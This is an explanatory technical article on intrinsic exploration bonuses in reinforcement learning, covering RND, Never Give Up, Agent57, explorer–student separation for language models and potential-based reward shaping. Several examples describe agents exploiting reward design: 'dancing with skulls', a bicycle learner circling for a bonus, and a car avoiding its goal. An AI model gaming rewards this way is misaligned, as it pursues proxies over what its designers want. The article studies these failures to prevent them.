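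ACWI gave no clear advantage in the fifth task, a large empty room with a goal. Almost every return there was zero until the agent first reached the goal. With so little variation in returns, the correlation carried no useful information, so β(s) stayed close to 1 and the agent behaved as if the coefficient were constant. The method didn't break down, but it didn't help when an agent most needs guidance.

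In two of the door tasks, most weights had fallen close to 0.1 by the end of training. Nguyen and Nguyen interpret this as a shift from exploring to collecting task reward, but their objective doesn't clearly support that interpretation. Multiplying every weight in a batch by the same number leaves the correlation unchanged, so the correlation can favour some states over others but can't indicate that the bonus is too large overall. Only the penalty acts on the overall level, and it pulls the weights up towards 1. The weights may instead have fallen because low weights in most states make the bonus stand out in a few.

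### Useful or redundant

A high correlation between bonus and task return can mean that the bonus leads the agent to reward. It can equally mean that the bonus lies along a route the agent already takes for the sake of the reward. Consider four places that all offer the same bonus:

| Place | Task return that followed | Already in the value estimate? | Effect of correlation on the weight | Is a bonus needed? |
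|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doorway on a well-learned route | High | Yes | Raises it | No |
| Doorway on a route found once | High | No | Raises it | Yes |
| Untried passage to a larger reward | None so far | No | Lowers it | Yes |
| Dead end | None | Nothing to include | Lowers it | No |

Correlation gives the right answer in the second and fourth rows. In the first row, it strengthens a bonus that counts the same value twice. In the third, it weakens the bonus that would have led to the larger reward, because the benefit hasn't appeared in any return yet.

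A better test for the first row would correlate the bonus with G − V̂(s), the part of the return that the agent's estimate of task value did not predict. This difference averages zero on the well-learned route, so the doorway would gain no weight. On the newly found route, it is positive until the value has spread back to earlier states. Like the test that hides a result from the agent, this test needs a value estimate for the task reward alone.

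The third row is harder because no statistic computed from past returns can measure the value of a passage that the agent hasn't explored. EIPO's comparison of two policies has the same limitation until one of them goes through the passage. Before then, the agent has to rely on a prior belief that new places are worth exploring, which a novelty bonus supplies.

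## Separate value heads and separate policies

Several of the tests for double counting need an estimate of task return that excludes bonuses. An agent can learn one if its network has two value heads, outputs that estimate task return and intrinsic return separately. Burda and colleagues gave their RND agent two heads so that they could treat the two rewards differently, not to test for double counting.

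### Why RND has two heads

A return is a sum of rewards, so the agent can estimate its two parts separately and add them:

V(s) = V_E(s) + β V_I(s)

With one value head, both rewards must have the same discount factor. Burda and colleagues used γ_E = 0.999 for the task reward and γ_I = 0.99 for the bonus. A reward 500 steps away keeps about 61% of its value at 0.999 but less than 1% at 0.99. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, so the task head needs the higher discount factor.

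Two value heads also let the agent treat the end of a game differently for each reward. The agent can keep exploring after it loses, so Burda and colleagues let the intrinsic return continue into the next game. If that return stopped at "game over", the agent might avoid a risky jump towards an unexplored room, because failing would forfeit all future bonuses. Continuing the task return in the same way would let the agent collect a reward near the start, lose on purpose, and repeat this forever.

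The bonus also changes during training, while the task reward stays the same. Suppose a room has a task return of 1 and a weighted bonus return that falls from 0.8 to 0.1 as the room becomes familiar. A single head has to relearn the total as it falls from 1.8 to 1.1. With two heads, the estimate of task return can stay at 1.

The program divides the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic returns, which keeps the bonus on a steady scale. It also limits each task reward to between −1 and 1. It then weights the task reward by 2 and the bonus by 1, which is equivalent to β = ½.

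Burda and colleagues tested these choices on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Raising γ_E from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the score, but raising γ_I to 0.999 as well made it worse. Letting the intrinsic return continue past "game over" increased the number of rooms the agent explored, though its average score stayed about the same. When both returns stopped at "game over" and had the same discount, two heads could help only by improving the estimates, and a single head did slightly better. Two heads were therefore useful in these experiments because they allowed the two rewards to have different discounts and episode boundaries.

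### Accurate estimates of a biased sum

The RND agent learns with PPO, which makes an action more likely if it has a positive advantage, meaning that its return is higher than the policy's average from the same state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The program calculates an advantage for each reward, but it trains the policy on the weighted sum A_E + βA_I.

Suppose β = ½ and the agent is next to a moving skull, where it walks to the exit half the time and jumps over the skull the other half. Walking to the exit has a task return of 1 and an intrinsic return of 0.2. Jumping has a task return of 0.6 and an intrinsic return of 1.4. Each kind of return therefore averages 0.8.

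| Action | A_E | A_I | A_E + ½A_I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the exit | +0.2 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Jump over the skull | −0.2 | +0.6 | +0.1 |

Every estimate in the table is correct, yet training makes the agent jump more often, and each jump lowers task return by 0.4. A single head that estimated the mixed return correctly would have the same effect. Two heads can make the estimates more accurate, but the policy still maximizes r_E + βr_I. In this example the agent would learn to walk to the exit only if β were below ⅓.

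The task head doesn't fully reveal the loss either, because V_E estimates the task return of the agent's current policy. Once the agent always jumps, V_E settles at 0.6, even though another policy could earn 1.

Burda and colleagues saw something like this and called it "dancing with skulls". Once an agent had collected all the task rewards it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. In *Montezuma's Revenge* it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous situations are hard to reach and survive, so they are rare in the agent's experience and keep earning a bonus.

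The agent doesn't necessarily lose task reward by dancing with the skull. When it has found no further task reward, its task advantages are all close to zero, so even a small bonus determines what it does. Exploring is reasonable then, but the bonus leads the agent to the skull instead of to something useful.

In the same game, the bonus was also too small where the agent needed it. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. To finish the level, the agent has to save two keys for the last two doors, which means passing two easier doors that would reward it immediately. The bonus for saving the keys was too small to make up for those rewards, and the agent finished the level only occasionally. Separate value heads can't correct a bonus that is too large or too small.

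### Never Give Up

To remove the bias, at least one policy's objective must exclude the bonus. In *Never Give Up*, Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) trained 32 policies, each with its own β from 0 to 0.3. A single network takes the choice of β as an input and estimates the action values for all of them. The discount factor is 0.997 for the policy with β = 0 and falls to 0.99 for the most exploratory one.

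The bonus in Never Give Up is high for observations unlike any others in the same episode. An RND factor multiplies it by up to 5 if the observation is also unlike those in earlier episodes. The comparison within an episode restarts each time, so the bonus never fades, and a policy trained on it stays biased permanently. For this reason, Badia and colleagues included a policy with no bonus in its reward (β = 0) and reported that policy's scores.

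Only the policy with β = 0 is free of the bonus. By default it learns from task reward in episodes that it played itself, so it doesn't train on the explorers' data. But it shares its network weights with them. Whatever the network learns while exploring, such as how to recognize a ladder, is then available for the task as well. (The network also receives the size of the last bonus as an input, so this policy can observe the bonus even though it isn't rewarded for it.)

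The table compares an agent without a bonus, an agent with a single policy trained on the mixed reward, and the β = 0 policy from the family. The scores are averages over three runs.

| Game | No bonus | One policy with a bonus | β = 0 policy in a family of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | 20.9 | −9.4 | 19.6 |
| *Breakout* | 838 | 864 | 533 |
| *Beam Rider* | 111,100 | 114,600 | 68,700 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2,300 | 8,700 | 10,400 |
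| *Private Eye* | 32,500 | 60,600 | 100,000 |
| *Pitfall!* | −3.5 | 9,400 | 8,400 |

In *Pong*, the bonus severely lowered the single policy's score, and using separate policies recovered nearly all of the loss. In *Pitfall!*, the β = 0 policy scored thousands of points while the agent without a bonus scored none, even though both learned only from task reward. The shared weights apparently gave the β = 0 policy access to what the exploratory policies had learned. When half of each policy's training data came from policies with a different β, the average score on three hard exploration games fell slightly.

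Sharing weights can also lower task scores. In *Breakout* and *Beam Rider*, the β = 0 policy scored far less than either alternative. Badia and colleagues suspect that representations learned for the bonus still interfered with the task. The single policy did well in both games despite its bonus, so the bonus alone can't explain the loss. The problem may be fitting different policies into one network, since a family of only two scored about as badly.

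A policy without a bonus can also be worse at the task than one with a bonus. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the most exploratory policy scored higher than the β = 0 policy. Scoring above about 16,000 points requires reaching the second level, which takes many moves that earn no immediate task reward and some that the agent can't undo. The exploratory policy made those moves for the bonus, while the β = 0 policy couldn't yet connect them to the later reward.

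### Agent57

*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) made two main changes to Never Give Up. It gave each return its own network and added a procedure for choosing which policy to run.

The two networks estimate Q_E and Q_I, and a policy with coefficient β takes the action with the highest Q_E + βQ_I. Each network learns from its own reward, but both assume the same next action a′, the one that this policy would take:

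Q_E(s, a) ← E[ r_E + γ Q_E(s′, a′) ]

Q_I(s, a) ← E[ r_I + γ Q_I(s′, a′) ]

Multiplying the second line by β and adding it to the first gives the ordinary Bellman recursion for the reward r_E + βr_I. Badia and colleagues use this to prove that the separate estimates lead to the same optimal policy as a single estimate of the mixed return. As with RND's two heads, the split affects how well the agent learns its objective but doesn't change the objective, which includes the bonus unless β is 0.

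Better estimates matter most when the two returns differ greatly in size. Badia and colleagues showed this in an empty room of 15 by 15 cells with one coin. Touching the coin earns 1 and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts up to 200 steps. The best task policy walks straight to the coin, while the best policy for a large enough bonus avoids the coin and visits every other cell. If each new cell gives a bonus of 1 and β is 0.3, visiting 200 cells earns 60 before discounting. If one network represents both policies, an error of only 2% on the exploratory one could then be 1.2, which is more than the coin is worth.

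In the experiment, the β = 0 policy with a shared network increasingly failed to collect the coin as the researchers raised the largest β in the family. With separate networks, it was far less sensitive to that value. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), which builds on Agent57, says the separation is meant to prevent the training signals for the two returns from interfering with each other. On ten difficult Atari games, Agent57's average score (as a percentage of human performance, capped at 100) fell by more than 20% without the separation.

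A bandit algorithm chooses the policy, treating each of the 32 combinations of β and γ as a slot-machine arm. It picks a combination before each episode and records the total task reward afterwards. While gathering data, it picks at random half the time. Otherwise it favours combinations that have scored well in the last 160 episodes or that it has rarely tried. A similar bandit, with far fewer random choices, picks the policy for evaluation.

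The bandit can move away from the bonus without a fixed schedule. In *Gravitar*, it mostly selected exploratory policies early in training and policies with a smaller β later. In *Hero*, it generally selected a high β throughout, so Agent57's final policy sometimes still includes the bonus. The bandit evaluates each policy only by the task reward it collects in the current episode, so an episode that scores nothing gets no credit, even if it makes a discovery useful for later training.

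Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games, six more than Never Give Up, but it needed 78 billion frames. A comparison in the Agent57 paper suggests that the bonus helped mainly on the hardest games. An agent without the bonus, using a similar bandit to choose only among discount factors, beat the benchmark on 54 games. Its median score was 2,358% of human performance, higher than Agent57's 1,933%.

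### An explorer and a task policy

In a fuller separation, one policy explores to gather data and another learns from that data using only the task reward. The idea predates deep learning. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (Punjwani and Goldblum, 2026) cites a 2006 method by Şimşek and Barto that rewarded the explorer for improvements in a separate task value function, which was learned without that reward. In 2021, Whitney et al. and Schäfer et al. each proposed deep reinforcement learning methods that train separate policies for exploration and for the task.

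In the skull example, an explorer could jump for as long as the bonus lasted. If the explorer's data also contained enough walks to the exit, the task policy would learn that the exit returns 1 and the skull 0.6, and would choose the exit. β would affect which data the explorer collected, but it wouldn't enter the task policy's objective.

The drawback of separate policies is that the task policy has to learn from actions it wouldn't have taken. Suppose the best route takes ten moves, and the explorer makes the right move 10% of the time at each one. It would follow the whole route once in 10 billion attempts. Some methods correct for this mismatch by giving rare sequences more weight, but here the weight would be 10 billion, so a single lucky episode would outweigh all the others.

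Retrace, the learning rule in Never Give Up and Agent57, prevents extreme weights by capping the weight for each action at 1. When the data contains an action that the task policy would never take, the weight is 0, and rewards after that action no longer count directly towards the value estimates for earlier actions. Those rewards then have to spread back through the value estimates, which takes longer.

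Missing data is harder to correct. If the explorer never tries an action, the network still produces an estimate for it, perhaps 1.3 when the true return is 0.2. The task policy then prefers that action. Trying the action would soon reveal the mistake, but a task policy that collects no data never tries it. Designers can reduce the problem by letting the task policy collect some of the data, or by limiting how far it moves from the policy that collected the data, as EIPO does.

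A distracted explorer also collects poor data. In another test of Never Give Up, the agent had to explore mazes whose walls changed colour at random on every step. An agent with an ordinary RND bonus learned to avoid the walls, because touching one ended the episode, but it didn't learn to explore, because moving back and forth between two cells was enough to produce new images. A task policy trained on such data would have almost nothing to learn from, even though its own objective contained no bonus.

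### Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization

Another way to connect the two kinds of policy is to let task reward determine where the explorers start. Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, do this with a base policy and several explorers, each with its own intrinsic reward. Each round has four steps:

1. Every explorer starts as a copy of the base policy.
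2. Each one makes a few updates, five in the experiments, to increase its own intrinsic return.
3. The program measures how much task reward each explorer now earns, and how changing its weights would increase that amount.
4. It works backwards through the updates to find how the base policy should change so that its explorers would earn more task reward. The explorers that earn the most get the greatest weight.

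In Cho and Tran's two-dimensional illustration, the best point for the task is (0, 0) and the best point for the bonus is (0, −2). If each exploratory update covers a fifth of the remaining distance to (0, −2), the best place for the base policy is about (0, 4.1), so that five updates carry the explorer almost exactly to (0, 0).

The method's final policy is therefore the best explorer, whose last five updates followed the bonus. Task reward determines where those updates begin and which explorer the method selects. Each explorer collects its own data, which avoids much of the difficulty of learning from another policy's actions, but the method needs six batches of experience for every update to the base policy.

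Cho and Tran report better performance than earlier methods in several environments with sparse rewards. They acknowledge that their update is a biased estimate of the direction that would improve the base policy, so it doesn't guarantee steady improvement. The method can find the best task policy only if some starting point leads to it within the allotted updates. Using fewer updates makes this more likely but reduces exploration. Adding more intrinsic rewards also helps but requires more data.

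### A novelty bonus for language models

Punjwani and Goldblum's October 2026 study applies the separation to language models learning to solve math problems. "RLVR" in the title stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. The researchers trained two Qwen3 models and a Ministral model, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, using DAPO, a standard RLVR method.

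A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. The novelty bonus is an RND error, computed from the model's internal representation of its solution. Only correct solutions receive it, because a bonus for every solution made training unstable and could reward the model for solutions that were new but nonsensical. Very long solutions incur a penalty, but a correct solution always earns more than a wrong one.

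Even so, the bonus can make the model less accurate. Suppose a familiar method succeeds 95% of the time and a new one 80%, giving average task rewards of 0.9 and 0.6. If each correct solution by the new method also earns a bonus of β r_I = 0.5, its average rises to 1.0, and training favours the less reliable method until the bonus fades.

Adding the bonus directly to the reward (β = 0.5) slightly lowered accuracy compared with DAPO alone. It also pushed the models below their starting level on tests of general abilities, such as knowledge, logic and following instructions. The training reward covers only mathematics, so it can't reveal or correct such losses. Punjwani and Goldblum call these drops modest but speculate that larger training runs could increase them.

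Their alternative, Exploration-Distillation, uses two copies of the original model:

1. The explorer trains for 200 updates on correctness plus the bonus.
2. A filter removes solutions that are wrong, too long or repetitive. For each problem it keeps only the shortest remaining solution, up to 500 in total.
3. The student, the other copy, learns to imitate those written solutions, or traces.
4. The student trains for 100 more updates on correctness, without a bonus.

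The procedure can also run for several rounds with several explorers. Each round starts from the latest student, and the total number of reinforcement learning updates stays at 300. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on five mathematics benchmarks, with one attempt per problem.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.4 | 61.1 | 28.0 |
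| DAPO | 45.6 | 62.6 | 29.6 |
| DAPO with the bonus | 45.1 | 62.2 | 29.2 |
| DAPO, four times as many updates | 47.3 | 63.6 | 30.9 |
| Explorer and student, one round | 48.9 | 64.7 | 32.2 |
| Explorers and students, several rounds | 51.8 | 66.5 | 34.8 |

The student kept its advantage when the models had many attempts. With 64 attempts per problem, the smaller Qwen3 model solved 83.0% of problems after several rounds, compared with 74.6% with DAPO.

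Removing the bonus from the final model's reward can't account for most of this gain. The direct bonus lowered accuracy by only about half a point, while a single round of Exploration-Distillation beat plain DAPO by two to three points. Separating the models wasn't enough by itself either. On one benchmark, the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, DAPO scored 50.1%. The student scored 52.8% with both filtered traces and the final stage of training, but 49.8% when either was left out. The paper's tables don't include an explorer trained without a bonus, so they don't show how much of the gain came from novelty and how much from the student imitating short, correct solutions.

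### Whether the explorer's habits reach the student

The student never receives a bonus, but it imitates text from a model that did. The filter checks the answer, the length and whether the text repeats itself, but not the reasoning, so a trace with a false step can pass if the answer is right. The student's later training rewards only the answer, so it might not remove a habit of false reasoning learned from these traces.

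Some of the explorer's behaviour reaches the student. Punjwani and Goldblum counted the different final answers the smaller Qwen3 model gave to each AIME problem over repeated attempts. With plain DAPO, the figure was 8.5.

| Explorer's β | Different answers, explorer | Different answers, student |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.6 | 9.6 |
| 0.5 | 12.6 | 9.9 |
| 0.75 | 14.4 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 16.3 | 9.3 |
| 2 | 23.6 | 7.9 |

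Up to β = 0.75, a more varied explorer produced a slightly more varied student, which is one of the method's aims. Above that, the explorer became much more erratic while the student became less varied, and at β = 2 the student gave fewer different answers than the model trained with plain DAPO. The student evidently didn't copy the explorer's scattered guesses, because most were wrong and the filter removed them.

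Punjwani and Goldblum make conflicting comments about large bonuses. They write that the student doesn't inherit the explorer's decline even at β = 2, but also that a large β harms the student. Both could be true if an erratic explorer gives the student worse examples without passing on its own faults.

They also measured how well the models' reasoning supported their final answers. The bonus usually weakened this connection in the explorers, though only mildly by the last round. The students reportedly avoided most of this decline, and they also avoided the losses on the general tests. The traces could still pass on a habit that those tests don't measure. Comparing the student with one taught by an explorer trained without the bonus would be a more direct way to look for it.

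## Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Training a separate policy keeps the bonus out of the final agent's objective. A designer can also leave the bonus in, but choose a form whose total comes out the same whatever the agent does. Each state s gets a number Φ(s), its potential, and the bonus is the change in potential over one step, with the new potential discounted:

r_I = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

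Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding a potential-based shaping bonus to the task reward does not change the set of best policies.

### Why the potentials cancel

Suppose the agent starts in s₀ and passes through s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted sum of its bonuses is

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

Each potential after the first appears twice with opposite signs. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left, and if Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, the first of these terms shrinks to zero as n grows. The bonuses therefore add −Φ(s₀) to the return of every path from s₀. The same sum works from any later state, so the best action values for the combined reward are

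Q*(s, a) − Φ(s)

The subtracted amount is the same for every action in s, so the ranking of the actions doesn't change.

The proof requires a potential that depends only on the state and stays fixed during training. The task must either go on forever or end in a single final state, whose potential the designer can set to 0. The size of the bonus doesn't matter, because β times a potential is another potential. Ng and colleagues also proved that if a bonus for moving between states doesn't have this form, it changes the best policy in some environment.

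Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, describe a 1998 experiment in which a program learning to ride a bicycle earned a bonus for moving towards a goal. The program learned to ride in small circles, collecting the bonus on each lap without ever reaching the goal. Defining the bonus as a change in potential would have prevented this, because the program would have lost on the half of each circle leading away from the goal what it gained on the other half.

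Ng and colleagues suggested using V* as the potential when the designer knows it. In the maze with the goal 14 moves from the start, Φ is then about 0.25 at the start and 1 beside the goal. Every move along a shortest route earns a combined reward of exactly 0. Bumping into a wall at the start earns 0.9 × 0.254 − 0.254, or about −0.025, and a step away from the goal earns about −0.048. An agent that looks only one move ahead can therefore follow a shortest route to the goal.

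This bonus uses the same value, V*, as Marklund and colleagues' three-state example, where rewarding the agent with V* for being in a state kept it at the instrumental goal forever. Using V* as a potential avoids this problem because the agent gets the bonus for arriving in a state and nothing more for staying there.

### The ten-step test with a potential

In the ten-step example, a test was worth 2 to a planner before subtracting its penalty c, and a bonus of 2 made the planner test at c = 3, when it shouldn't. If the potential is instead 0 before the test, 2 after it, and 0 again at the end, with γ = 1, the agent earns 2 for testing and loses 2 at the end of the episode.

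The planner expects 8 − c + 2 − 2 = 8 − c if it tests and 6 if it doesn't, so it tests when c is below 2, as it did without the bonus. An agent that considers only the next reward compares 2 − c for testing with 0 for declining, so it also tests when c is below 2, whereas without the potential it would never have tested.

But the bonus doesn't help the fixed-belief agent. This agent adds up reward over the whole episode, including the later deduction, so it values testing at 6 − c + 2 − 2 = 6 − c. It declines to test at any positive c, although an ordinary bonus of 2 would have corrected its error exactly. A cancelling bonus doesn't count the same benefit twice, but it also can't supply a missing benefit to an agent that accounts for the cancellation.

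Early in training, the estimates for later states of an agent that learns from experience don't yet include the deduction, so the bonus draws the agent to the test. Once the deduction has spread back through the estimates, the bonus stops drawing it there, but by then the agent may have learned what the test is worth. Forbes and colleagues cite a 2003 result by Wiewiora that formalizes this for state potentials by showing that shaping a learner's reward is equivalent to giving it better starting values.

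### Episode ends and training history

The potential must return to 0 at the end of the episode. When an episode stops after N steps, the bonuses sum to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), and the agent's choices can affect the first term. If the potential stayed at 2 after the test, the planner would keep the extra 2 and test at c = 3 again. Grześ pointed out this problem in 2017 and solved it by setting the potential to 0 at the last step, whatever state the episode ends in.

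Ordinary curiosity bonuses fall outside the 1999 theorem for a different reason. A count-based bonus is 1 for the first visit to a room and smaller for the tenth, and an RND bonus depends on everything the predictor has trained on. The room is the same state each time, so no fixed function Φ(s) can produce these changing amounts. The bonuses are also never negative, so they can't cancel each other out.

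Forbes and colleagues extend the theorem to potentials that may depend on anything, including the whole of training. In an episode of N steps, the best policies stay the same if the expected value of

γ^(N−t) Φ_N − Φ_t

doesn't depend on the action at step t, for every t before the end. Setting the final potential to 0 is one way to meet this condition, provided Φ_t doesn't depend on the action either. They found another that works for most existing bonuses and doesn't require the designer to invent a potential.

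### Paying now and deducting later

Their method, Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM), pays the agent its usual bonus at every step except the last. At the last step, it deducts everything the agent has received. In an episode with steps 0 to N − 1, the final bonus is

−Σ γ^(n+1−N) r_I(n), summed over n from 0 to N − 2

The power of γ makes the deduction larger for an older bonus, so the agent gains nothing by delaying the end of the episode. With γ = 0.9, a bonus of 1 at step 0 of a four-step episode leads to a deduction of 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, at step 3. Discounted back to step 0, the deduction is exactly 1, which cancels the bonus.

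The best policy stays the same because the agent's actions from any step t onward can't change the total of its remaining bonuses and deductions. Future bonuses and the deductions for them add up to zero, which leaves only the deduction for bonuses the agent received before t, and those are already fixed.

The last step of the argument needs an assumption, which Forbes and colleagues call "future-agnostic": a bonus may depend on the agent's past and present actions but not on later ones. Counts, ICM and RND meet it. Most empowerment bonuses don't, according to Forbes and colleagues, because the amount credited to a state depends partly on what the agent does next. (Exact empowerment doesn't depend on what the agent goes on to do, so it would seem to be safe. The difficulty is with learned versions that score the actions the agent goes on to take.)

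PBIM can mislead an agent early in training. If the bonuses are all positive, the deduction at the last step makes the reward there extremely negative, and the agent may learn to treat the end of an episode as bad, even when the goal is there. A normalized version therefore subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, so that the bonuses and deductions both average zero.

### Generalized Reward Matching

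Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) lets the designer choose when each deduction happens. A matching function m(t, i) gives the share of the bonus from step i that the agent pays back at step t:

r′_I(t) = r_I(t) − Σ γ^(i−t) m(t, i) r_I(i), summed over i from 0 to t

The shares for each bonus must add up to 1, and no deduction may come before the bonus it offsets. Forbes and colleagues prove that every such scheme preserves the best policies if the original bonus is future-agnostic. They also prove that every potential-based bonus that meets their condition has an equivalent in this form.

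Forbes and colleagues tested schemes that deduct each bonus after a fixed delay of D steps, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. With D = 0 the deduction cancels the bonus immediately, and with D at least as long as the episode the scheme is PBIM. A longer delay makes it harder for the agent to learn that bonuses are worthless in the long run, which they count as an advantage. This fits the ten-step example, where the bonus worked only on agents that didn't foresee the deduction.

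The main test was an 8-by-8 DoorKey map, where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal worth 1. The bonus was α divided by the number of visits to a position in that episode. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, an agent beside the goal loses 0.005 by waiting a step, but gains 0.0125, 0.0083 and 0.00625 on the second, third and fourth visits to its cell, so waiting increases its return. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, it loses 0.01 by waiting and gains at most 0.0025.

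The table gives average steps per episode at the end of training, out of a maximum of 640. Lower is better.

| Bonus | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 634.8 |
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 62.0 |
| PBIM | 37.1 | 634.7 |
| PBIM, normalized | 36.4 | 51.2 |
| GRM, D = 10, normalized | 36.8 | 38.0 |
| GRM, D = 1, normalized | 36.9 | 37.5 |
| GRM, D = 1 | 36.2 | 35.7 |

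In the second setting, the agent without a bonus never learned the task, and the agent with an ordinary bonus learned it but took a slow route. GRM kept most of the benefit and removed nearly all the delay. Plain PBIM also never learned the task, even though it has the same guarantee as the others. GRM with D = 1 and no normalization reached the shortest routes but needed 5.9 million steps, compared with 1.2 million for D = 10. Forbes and colleagues measured the spread across 16 parallel copies of the environment, not across repeated training runs, so small differences in the table mean little.

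In a second test, the agent had to walk along a cliff edge to a goal 13 moves away, a task it could learn without a bonus. Plain Q-learning found the best route in about 500 episodes, while an agent with an ordinary RND bonus took about 4,000 to earn similar rewards. The normalized schemes converged about as fast as plain Q-learning. Without normalization, the RND bonus still distracted agents trained with PBIM or a delay of 10.

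### Bonuses that depend on the action

A more serious problem is that the deduction grows with the length of the episode. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 at the first step leads to a deduction at the last step of about 615 in a 640-step episode and more than 500 million in a 2,000-step episode.

Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tried PBIM with RND in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where episodes can be very long, and PBIM never scored a point. They ran each version only once. GRM did best with D = 1, but it still scored significantly lower than ordinary RND. PIES, which shrinks the bonus to zero, did well at first and declined as the bonus ran out halfway through training.

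Their alternative, ADOPS, doesn't cancel the bonus. It uses separate estimates of task return and intrinsic return, and it adjusts the bonus only where the bonus would reverse a judgement based on the task alone:

- If an action's estimated task return is below the policy's average in that state, ADOPS lowers the bonus until the combined return is slightly below average too.
- If the estimated task return is average or better, ADOPS raises the bonus until the combined return is at least average.

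In the earlier example with the skull, walking to the exit had a combined advantage of −0.1 and jumping had +0.1, although walking was better for the task. ADOPS raises the bonus for walking by 0.1 and lowers the bonus for jumping by slightly more than 0.1. Walking then has a combined advantage of 0 and jumping has slightly less. The order is now correct, but the gap is tiny, whereas the task reward alone would separate the two by 0.4.

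ADOPS lets total bonuses differ between actions, which no potential-based scheme allows. It also doesn't require episodes or the future-agnostic assumption, so it could in principle use empowerment. However, its guarantee depends on accurate value estimates and on training that doesn't settle on a policy when changing a single action would clearly improve it.

A new agent lacks accurate estimates. Before it finds any reward, all its task estimates are equal, so ADOPS never lowers a bonus and the agent explores freely. But if the agent has found a reward of 0.3 on the left and has not yet found the reward of 1 on the right, its estimates favour the left, and ADOPS lowers the bonus for exploring the right.

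Because the estimates improve during training, a variant called ADOPES phases the adjustment in gradually. ADOPES scored significantly higher than ordinary RND over 20 runs of each (p = 0.038). Every version of ADOPS scored higher on average than RND and significantly higher than PIES, but all these results come from one game.

### Potentials over the whole history

Lidayan and colleagues let the potential depend on the history h, everything the agent has observed so far in training. With h′ as the history one step later, the bonus is

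r_I = γΦ(h′) − Φ(h)

A potential of this kind can measure what the agent has learned as well as where it is. For example, Φ could be the number of different states the agent has visited.

The first theorem of Lidayan and colleagues is about learning algorithms, which are the policies of a Bayes-adaptive MDP. A bonus leaves the Bayes-optimal algorithm unchanged in every environment if and only if it has this form. The "if" part follows from the same telescoping sum, with histories in place of states. For the "only if" part, suppose a bonus departs from the form by Δ at some step. They construct an environment in which one action is better than another by half of Δ, so the bonus reverses the choice.

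The theorem applies directly to the outer training process in meta-reinforcement learning. It was tested on a problem with two slot-machine arms that pay 1 with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. The learner, a neural network with a memory, gets ten pulls and then faces a new pair in random order. It sees only the true rewards, while the outer process also receives the bonus.

At first, the outer process produces learners that keep trying both arms for too long. Lidayan and colleagues therefore set Φ to the number of pulls of whichever arm paid out first. Over ten runs, the resulting bonus produced good learners sooner, and the learners still reached the best strategy. They never reached it when the same number was used directly as a bonus. If a learner pulls at random until something pays, the worse arm pays first one time in ten, and the direct bonus then rewards the learner for staying with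 that arm.

### Potentials that rise and level off

An ordinary agent looks for the best policy for one episode rather than choosing a learning algorithm, and the potential it has built up carries over to the next episode. Lidayan and colleagues' second theorem covers this case for potentials that are bounded and never decrease.

Within an episode of N steps, the bonuses again cancel except for the potential at the start, which the agent can't change, and γᴺ times the potential at the end, which it can. A bounded potential that never falls must eventually level off. After some point in training, no episode adds more than ε to it, so the bonus can't make up for losing more than ε of task return. From then on, any policy that is best for the combined reward is within ε of the best for the task. The theorem doesn't limit how long training takes to reach that point.

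It also assumes that all episodes have the same length. Once Φ has levelled off, the bonus at each step is γΦ − Φ, a small constant penalty if Φ is positive. The penalty doesn't matter if the agent can't avoid it, but an agent that can end the episode early has a reason to. Lidayan and colleagues handle early endings by adding the remaining bonuses at the final step.

The simplest test had 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10. With Φ as the number of different levers tried and γ = 0.9, an agent that has tried k levers gets a bonus of 0.9 − 0.1k for a new lever and −0.1k for an old one. The bonus for a new lever is always 0.9 higher, and once the agent has tried all 100, every pull has the same bonus of −10. A deep Q-learning agent with this bonus tried more levers than one without it and settled on the right lever. An agent with a bonus for variety in its last ten pulls kept alternating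 between that lever and useless ones.

The Mountain Car test used PPO. A car in a valley loses 1 per step until it reaches a flag at the top of one slope, and it isn't powerful enough to get there without first backing up the other slope. The researchers compared three bonuses based on displacement, the car's distance from the lowest point:

- A bonus of four times the displacement led the car to avoid the flag. Anywhere more than 0.25 from the bottom, it earned more than it lost, so finishing would have ended its income.
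- Displacement as an ordinary potential Φ(s) preserved the best policy but didn't help the agent learn. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that this is because the car loses the bonus each time it rolls back.
- With the greatest displacement so far in training as Φ(h), smoothed over time, the agent learned to reach the flag sooner than without a bonus.

Both potentials leave the best policy unchanged, but only the third bonus suits the task, because the car needs to roll back to build up speed and this bonus does not penalize that.

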